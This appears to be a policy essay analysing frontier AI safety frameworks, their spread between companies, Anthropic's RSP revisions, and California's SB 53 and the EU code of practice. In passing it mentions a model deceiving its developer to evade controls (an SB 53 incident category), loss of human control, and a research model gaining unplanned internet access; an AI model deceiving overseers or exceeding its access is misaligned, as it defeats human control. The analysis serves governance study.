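The first-draft view and the ceiling claim both predict that early laws will resemble company frameworks, so the resemblance doesn't favor either. The first-draft view predicts that later laws will require more, while the ceiling claim predicts that they will keep the same standard even as evidence of its weaknesses accumulates. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short a time to tell which is right. A law would be strong evidence against the ceiling claim if it set a minimum level of safety above what any company had volunteered and companies couldn't lower that minimum by editing their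 own documents.

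## The view that the form spreads and the conduct does not

Supporters and critics of the first-draft view disagree about how pledges affect laws, but both mostly assume that a safety framework changes how a company behaves. Sociologists who study organizations have doubted this kind of assumption since the 1970s.

### Adopting a structure to look responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organizations have so many departments, policies and written procedures. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers didn't carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to control much. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation, which was that departments, policies and procedures help managers coordinate complicated work.

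Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations adopt many structures because outsiders regard them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy, meaning that investors, courts and governments accept the organization as responsible. Legitimacy brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures work. For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs to guard against claims of negligence, even if it never enforces them. Another company pays for economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and let managers show that they followed a prudent procedure if the plan fails. A safety framework could likewise protect an AI company against claims of negligence and reassure its investors.

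General rules often fit particular work badly, and an organization that enforced them strictly would mostly create a public record of where they don't fit. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations keep the rules but let staff work around them, which they called decoupling. Organizations also avoid information that would expose the gap between rules and practice. Schools play down measures of achievement, and hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments accept credentials and stated goals at face value. As a result, organizations in the same industry tend to look alike on paper while their practice varies widely.

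Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to adopt the form without the conduct mainly where outsiders can't easily judge what an organization produces. A car's quality, for example, is much easier to judge than a high school graduate's education. Customers can find out within days whether an AI model writes good code, but they have almost no way to learn whether it could help someone make a pathogen. On this theory, an AI company's safety work is more likely to be ceremonial than its product development.

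They wrote that staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and did not accuse anyone of fraud. They also took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall.

Anthropic publicly reported that its biology tests were no longer very informative. This fits the theory poorly, because a company concerned only with appearances would have kept quiet. But candor can also win trust, so the disclosure is only modest evidence that Anthropic's safety practices have substance.

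### Three pressures to grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field come to resemble one another. They argued that the main force had shifted from market competition to the state and the professions, and described three processes that make organizations more alike.

**Coercive pressure** comes from those an organization depends on, such as governments, funders and large customers. It adopts what they want because refusing could cost it a license, a contract or an investment. Among AI companies, this would appear as a developer writing its first framework soon after a government or major customer asked for one. (Governments can respond to such pressure in the same way, by adopting foreign banking standards on paper, which researchers call mock compliance.)

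**Mimetic pressure** comes from uncertainty. When managers don't know what works, copying a respected rival takes little effort and is easy to defend if something goes wrong. An AI company would be responding to this pressure if it copied a leading developer's risk categories and thresholds without studying whether they suited its own models.

**Normative pressure** comes from professions. People who trained together and read the same research share an idea of good practice, and they take it with them when they change employers. Among AI companies, safety researchers who change jobs would then spread similar frameworks.

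A practice can spread through these pressures without anyone showing that it works. But useful practices can spread this way as easily as useless ones, since a government can demand a good test and a newly hired researcher can introduce one.

Organizations also shape the pressures that act on them. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of carmakers, which try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car so that rivals have to compete under them. Anthropic similarly hoped that its framework would inform laws, though its motives may have differed.

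### A broken rule and a useless one

In 2012 the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out that "decoupling" covered two problems. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule and doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but this does little to achieve the rule's purpose.

Suppose an AI company promises four weeks of outside testing for biological risks before each release. If it gives the testers only three days, its practice departs from its policy. It could also keep the promise but learn almost nothing about those risks, by giving four weeks to testers who don't know any biology.

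An inspector who asks for the testers' timesheets can catch the three-day test but would find nothing wrong with the four-week test, so the company would probably pass.

More inspection could even make the useless test harder to replace. Suppose a safety team has 100 working days before a launch. Running the required tests takes 40 days and writing them up takes 10, which leaves 50 to investigate odd results and devise better tests. If a new auditor asks for a detailed record of every step and the writing takes 45 days instead, only 15 days are left for that work. The company does better on the auditor's checklist, but its team has a reason to keep the old tests, because a new one would need a new set of records.

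Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made this problem central to his 1990s work on auditing. Auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it. Organizations then rearrange their work to make it easy to audit. Meyer and Rowan had already described inspection becoming a ceremony.

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework should find skipped tests. To find useless tests, the auditor would also need permission to question the choice of tests and enough expertise to run better ones.

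*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI company could complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The people who approved *Challenger*'s last launch sincerely believed it was safe.

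The Boeing 737 MAX is a similar case. Boeing gradually gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and judged each change acceptable. Its employees also did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

Barkett and colleagues see the same danger when an AI model passes its evaluations and then causes no visible harm, because people take this as proof that the evaluations were good. As they acknowledge, their cases show how such a drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Estimating that would require comparing these cases with organizations that followed similar procedures and had no disaster. They also apply their argument to AI more by analogy than by observing how developers make release decisions. Still, a gap between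 means and ends can open without anyone breaking a rule, as happened when Anthropic ran its biology tests but its models became too capable for them.

### When judges accept the structure as proof

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations rule* that US judges increasingly took empty procedures at face value in employment discrimination cases.

The civil rights laws of the 1960s prohibited discrimination but left employers unsure how to show they were complying. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal performance reviews. As these structures spread, lawyers told employers that they would protect against liability, and then made the same argument in court. Eventually judges began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance, although no discrimination statute explicitly required them. Edelman and her coauthors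 call this process legal endogeneity, because the people the law regulates help determine what it means.

They tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, they recorded:

- whether the judge mentioned such a structure;
- whether the judge treated it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred;
- whether the judge deferred to it, by inferring that the employer hadn't discriminated without examining whether the structure was adequate.

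Judges became more deferential over the period. They were most likely to defer when the employee had little power, and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favorable to employees.

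These results don't fully establish that deference decided the cases. Judges write opinions to justify their rulings, so some may have cited a grievance procedure to support a conclusion they had reached for other reasons. Employers with good procedures may also have had stronger cases, but judges who didn't ask whether a procedure worked couldn't have known which procedures were good.

Some of the structures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion were effective in increasing the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little.

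A judge applying SB 53 could face a similar problem. The judge could easily check whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group met and wrote a report, but would find it very hard to tell whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" reduced a model's risk. One condition for deference, a plaintiff with little power, would be missing, because California's Attorney General would bring the case. Deference may be a greater danger in ordinary lawsuits by people whom a model has harmed, where a company could offer its framework as evidence that it took reasonable care.

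The ceiling claim is about legislators who copy an industry's standard into a statute. Judges could produce much the same result after a statute has passed, even if the legislators wanted something stricter. This would take fewer steps in California, where SB 53 already makes the company's own document part of what the court enforces.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is a broader field than frontier safety, and most of the work is on topics such as fairness, privacy and explaining a model's outputs.

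In earlier studies, motivated employees often improvised fairness testing, or teams did it after a public scandal. Studies published after 2023 describe established procedures and specialized jobs. Some companies now judge employees' performance partly by the quality of their documentation.

They also found reasons to worry about "symbolic compliance", their term for when a company adopts structures, documents or reviews that satisfy regulators but don't materially change its practices or risks. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking because they lacked time and staff.

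Both kinds of decoupling appear in the review. In regulated fields such as finance and health care, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the expertise to do it. Elsewhere, practitioners ran the tests, but many applied all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model.

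Outside pressure sometimes produced more than paperwork. Staff used the prospect of regulation, including the EU's AI Act, to persuade managers to fund responsible-AI work, and some companies created roles and internal policies before anyone could enforce the rules. This is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, and at least some of it led companies to pay for people who could do the work.

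Deng and colleagues conclude only that symbolic compliance may already be emerging, and their evidence supports that caution. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, so much of the evidence is what employees said about their own work. Only two studies used controlled experiments. Most examined older kinds of AI rather than generative models, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that still need study. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but aren't fully independent of it. The review makes box-ticking at frontier developers plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

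### How to tell a shared form from a shared practice

All airlines use checklists and all surgeons scrub their hands, and this uniformity is not a sign that the practices are ineffective. Safety frameworks would look alike whether companies copied them because they worked, as in the first-draft view, or copied only their form, so the similarity of the documents doesn't show which view is right.

Beckert (2010) argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that the sociologists' focus on isomorphism is one-sided because institutions also diverge. Two AI frameworks with the same headings could have very different thresholds, and a researcher who compared only the headings would miss the difference.

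We can't tell from a company's motives whether adopting a safety practice will change its conduct. It might hire a safety team to impress investors, and the team might then take the job seriously.

Better evidence would come from how a company acts when its own procedure produces an unwelcome result. The two companies with the same pathogen rule would act differently only in that situation. A researcher could identify launches where a model had crossed a threshold and compare how often each developer postponed the release or added safeguards it hadn't already planned.

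This comparison requires some test results that show a problem. A company whose tests never find one may have safe models or weak tests. An outside tester could find out which by secretly giving the evaluation team a model already known to have the dangerous ability, much as inspectors carry fake weapons through airport security. If the team misses the ability, the tests don't work. If the team finds it but managers who don't know about the exercise keep the launch date anyway, the company has good tests and is ignoring them.

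## What carries a safety framework from one company to the next

The dates when companies adopted a practice, the parts that later companies left out and the promises that some have since loosened are better clues to why it spread than similarities between their documents, which can't show the reason.

### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit (Google DeepMind, 2024).

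At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe risks and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, according to METR's comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed the commitments later.

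In March 2025, a month after the deadline, a new edition of METR's comparison included twelve frameworks, one of them a draft from xAI. So at most twelve of the twenty signatories delivered on time, or eleven without the draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on the user's device.

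After that the total stopped growing. METR still counted twelve in December 2025. Williams and Freund gave the same number in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their early 2026 analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

### Four ways a practice can spread

Political scientists have long studied why one government adopts another's policy. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms:

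- Learning: a city adopts a rule after seeing how it worked elsewhere.
- Competition: a city considers what it could gain from its neighbors or lose to them. If it bans smoking in restaurants, for example, diners may go to the next town.
- Imitation: a city copies a larger one because it wants to be like it, whatever the results.
- Coercion: a state government pushes its cities toward a rule.

The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others.

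All four mechanisms can apply to companies. Shipan and Volden could separate them statistically because they had 25 years of decisions from hundreds of cities. Twelve companies that acted within eighteen months provide too little data to do the same. The companies may also have responded independently to the same jump in what their models could do, which wouldn't be diffusion.

### What the dates and documents show

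Government pressure best fits the timing of adoption. Companies published three frameworks in the eight months before the Seoul summit and nine in the ten months after it, and then the count stayed the same for a year. If companies had mainly been waiting to see whether frameworks worked, adoption would probably have been more gradual.

Still, "coercion" is a strong word for this pressure, since governments couldn't punish a company for missing the deadline, and eight signatories missed it. Companies that already planned to write a framework had the least reason to refuse the pledge, so it may have affected when they published more than whether they did.

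Legal deadlines may also have influenced what safety frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, either new or updated, as US and EU compliance dates approached.

Learning from other companies' experience explains the first wave poorly. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when all twelve companies already had frameworks, so none of them could have seen how Anthropic's policy worked once it called for stronger protection before adopting their own.

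Other companies could have learned smaller lessons from Anthropic. In October 2024 it moved its full round of tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Learning may also explain why, as Anthropic reports, some companies later installed bioweapons classifiers similar to its own. They could have done so after seeing that Anthropic's were affordable.

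Many companies also modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, and the excerpts that METR collected show close parallels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all define a biological threshold by how much a model helps someone with a basic technical or scientific education. But Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, wrote about malware and illegal discrimination and set no capability thresholds.

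Competition is harder to detect in the adoption dates. A company might publish a framework to attract cautious customers or staff, or decline to publish one because rivals without one save money. We would have better evidence of the first effect if, for example, a large customer had refused to buy from a developer without a framework. The second effect is easier to see in how companies later revised their promises.

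People can also carry a practice between organizations. Karnofsky worked with METR, then began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and later led the policy's 2026 rewrite. METR has also drafted example frameworks for companies and offered them advice. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

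The companies draw on some of the same people, which would make their documents similar almost regardless of how practices spread between them. An adviser can pass on lessons from one company's tests or reuse a familiar template.

The order of adoption, which Anthropic cites as a sign of its influence, doesn't show which mechanism was at work either. The UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies for its summit in November 2023, the month before OpenAI's framework appeared. OpenAI could have been copying Anthropic, responding to the government, or finishing work it had already begun. Early drafts and interviews with their writers would be more informative than the publication dates.

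### Which parts spread

METR's December 2025 comparison records how many of the twelve frameworks include each element.

| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
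| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to elicit a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that all twelve frameworks share are the ones a company can most easily meet through its existing practices. Fewer companies promised to elicit a model's full capabilities, which takes more work and is more likely to produce an unwelcome result.

Companies also agreed more about some dangers than others. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover hacking or malware. Only six specifically cover AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

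Promises to halt development or release have spread surprisingly widely. Six companies set conditions for halting both, five set conditions for one or the other, and Cohere set none. METR recorded only whether a framework contained such a condition, and the conditions differ greatly in strength.

Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the danger. If a rival releases a model that can do the same thing, Meta could arguably say its own model no longer uniquely enables the attack. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays the same whatever rivals release.

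Numerical limits on risk did not spread. Such a limit might cap the chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack at one in 100,000 a year. xAI and Magic, a startup that builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores, which measure performance on a test rather than the probability of harm. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while methods for assessing risk were still developing. Anthropic's biology results were so ambiguous that a precise limit might have looked more scientific than it was.

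### How a practice can spread downwards

Companies can also copy each other in weakening or dropping safety practices. Gilardi (2016), writing about governments, notes that researchers can study the abandonment of a policy as diffusion, just as they study its adoption.

Suppose three companies have similar models and test them before release for eight, six and two weeks. The first two have clauses in their frameworks that let them relax their testing if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. If both use the clause in full, all three end up testing for two weeks, and none has broken its framework.

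Escape clauses have become broader since 2023. METR had suggested its clause as a last resort, and Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic used the idea. Anthropic's first policy mentioned an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, applied whenever another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it also promised to press the US government to regulate.

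OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit had been "medium risk". OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, which had broadened its clause six months earlier. But the two companies also competed for the same customers, and either could have reached the same conclusion alone.

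Google DeepMind has taken a milder position, acknowledging that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This is a reason for common standards, but it does not by itself allow the company to lower its own.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language in Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

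Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It moved stronger measures, such as security against theft by government hackers, to a list of recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following unless others do.

Two new documents partly replace the old promises. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the public goals on which Anthropic grades itself.

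Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements for future safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker requirements and tightens them if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps some commitments to delay "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter to international security. If Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the risk from such a model is contained, it promises to delay the model when either no competitor is close to having a comparable one, or every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument of its own. These commitments don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which at least one close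 rival is careless.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model for this. In the example above, a company with this clause might not move from two weeks of testing to eight, because the extra six weeks would delay its launch.

### Karnofsky's reasons and the objections

Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would, within two years, cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without something like a pause, potentially lasting years.

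He doesn't think Anthropic should pause alone. He argues that some companies close behind it would treat a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford and others have made. He also thinks a pause might not alarm governments while the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and he worries that Anthropic would seem to be crying wolf.

Karnofsky's most interesting reason is that Anthropic's policy created enormous pressure to conclude from its tests that models lacked the relevant abilities. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could force a very damaging pause. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. A severe consequence can therefore make a promise look stronger but leave the company less willing to find that it applies.

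He expects the roadmap to work better because its goals are ambitious but achievable. Staff who missed the goals would still face embarrassment and poor performance reviews. He admits that the policy requires Anthropic to publish these documents but can't ensure they are good, and he hopes that outside comparison will make them good.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They agreed that Anthropic faces a real collective action problem and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened its existing safeguards, and that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

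Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but a report that admits the risk and justifies the release probably wouldn't. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to black out in its reports, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggested some inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals. They also argued that a company that believes only collective action can work should push harder for regulation.

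Gallagher treats Karnofsky's account as further evidence that competition erodes promises when companies judge their own compliance. Karnofsky would accept much of this, since he says voluntary policies can't keep the risk very low by themselves. They differ more on whether to keep a strict promise that a company probably won't honor. I am persuaded by Karnofsky's argument that such a promise can distort a company's judgment, but it also strengthens Gallagher's case for outside enforcement.

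Anthropic changed the policy because it expected a situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards. In July 2026 it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so the revision doesn't prove that a rival's conduct forced Anthropic to retreat.

### Later versions and other companies

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it had removed material from a public report, but it also reduced the group guaranteed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. None of these versions restored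 the old pause commitment. Version 3.4 was still the newest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind, at least, didn't do so in its next update. In April 2026 it added thresholds for less severe harm and raised its recommended security against misuse, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But it didn't adopt Anthropic-style Risk Reports, and it promised to involve outsiders only "as needed".

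OpenAI is a less clear case. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's 2026 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework came after it found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A company can therefore pause alone for a short time, which is consistent with Karnofsky's doubt that a frontier company would slow down significantly.

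OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind its rivals too. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a coordinated safety plan might be coming (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold.

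This plan is close to Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and applies the original if-then rule to all developers, but it is still only a proposal. In a commentary on the plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since the plan would require evidence before each step, but it won't constrain anyone until the companies agree on the thresholds and on who judges the evidence.

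## How safety frameworks were written into statutes and the EU code

In 2025, before companies had agreed on shared limits, the European Union and California each gave legal force to the safety framework, which companies had been publishing voluntarily for about two years. California passed a statute that requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. The EU used co-regulation, in which a law sets general duties and a code drafted with companies and independent experts describes how to meet them. New York and Illinois then borrowed from California's statute.

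### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first bill was much stricter than the law it eventually passed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework, detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer was following it. The developer would also have needed to be able to shut the model down, keep records that let others repeat its tests, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

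SB 1047 would also have let courts judge a developer against other companies' voluntary practices. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a judge could have considered whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company with a poor framework would have had to explain why its rivals did better, which might have strengthened the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for. But if every company had weakened its framework at once, a judge could not have detected the decline by comparing them.

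The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. A company that had spent $200 million on that computing would have risked $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. But he accepted the central idea, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe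 before acting.

Newsom had asked three academics to lead an expert report on what to do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They supported a "trust but verify" approach with cases from industries such as tobacco and oil, whose companies had known more about their products' dangers than the public did. Major AI developers were not very open either, averaging 31 percent in a 2024 index for transparency about how they reduce risks. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many companies had already published safety frameworks, and wanted policy to make sure developers "create and follow through on" such practices.

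Seat belt requirements are one example of successful regulation. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required seat belts in new cars nine years later, despite opposition from carmakers. California wrote safety frameworks into statute two years after Anthropic published its first one. Legislators in the 1960s had an easier decision because a seat belt's effect in a crash is fairly easy to measure, whereas nobody in 2025 had comparable evidence that safety frameworks prevent harm.

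The bill that became SB 53 shrank on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written days before the final vote, lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

- dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
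- raised the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million;
- let companies keep their assessments of models used only internally out of public view.

Dropping the audits removed much of the verification from the "trust but verify" approach. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said the audits were meant to carry out the expert report's advice on outside assessment. It had chosen 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

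SB 53 does little to address the objection about smaller models that Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so a small company with a dangerous model is exempt from most of the act's duties. The legislature conceded in the act's findings that such models might need another law later. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in demanding less of big companies, which seems closer to what the industry wanted than to what the veto message asked for.

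### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves to the company

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, protection of models against theft, and the handling of models that only the developer's staff can use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

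Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. However, the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If hackers steal a model that can help a beginner obtain a pathogen, the theft counts only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have counted it as soon as it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, one kind of incident counts even if nobody is hurt: a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier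 AI Law*, point out that the high bar for reporting spares companies work but may leave governments with less information about future dangers.

SB 53 leaves almost all the substance of the framework to the company. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the company picks its own tests, thresholds and safeguards, and decides how much risk is acceptable. Singer (a lead writer of the expert report) and Phillips-Robins describe this as a flexible arrangement that companies can fill in as best practices develop. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

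### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU four additional duties: to evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, large-scale harms), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no exemption for companies with low revenue. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

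The safety framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the act's list of duties. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, after independent experts had spent most of a year writing it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Some of the same people influenced both routes into law. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups and Markus Anderljung was vice-chair of another, and Bommasani and colleagues list both as reviewers of the California report. This is an example of the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, but applied to lawmakers instead of companies.

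A company that accepts the code's chapter on safety and security writes a framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It also sends the office a report on each covered model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
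- cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The code is much more detailed than SB 53 about testing. Signatories generally have to let qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early for evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but a company that doesn't want outside testing could search halfheartedly.

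The public may see less of a company's framework under the EU code than under California's law. A signatory to the code has to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risks, but the framework itself goes to a regulator that can judge it. California makes the framework public but assigns no agency to judge it. Its law is therefore more useful to outsiders who compare frameworks, as METR does.

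#### The effect of signing

Companies must meet the duties in the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Until the EU adopts formal technical standards, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet those duties. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way.

Suppose two companies, only one of which has signed the code, release similar models without independent evaluation, and neither qualifies for an exception. The signatory has broken a specific commitment that the Commission can point to. The other company can argue that its own staff tested the model equally well, and the Commission has to decide whether they did. Signing gives a company a clearer target but also makes its failures easier to identify. Signatories can still face enforcement, but the Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow the code, that companies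 that haven't signed may receive more requests for information, and that it may take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts of the code, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

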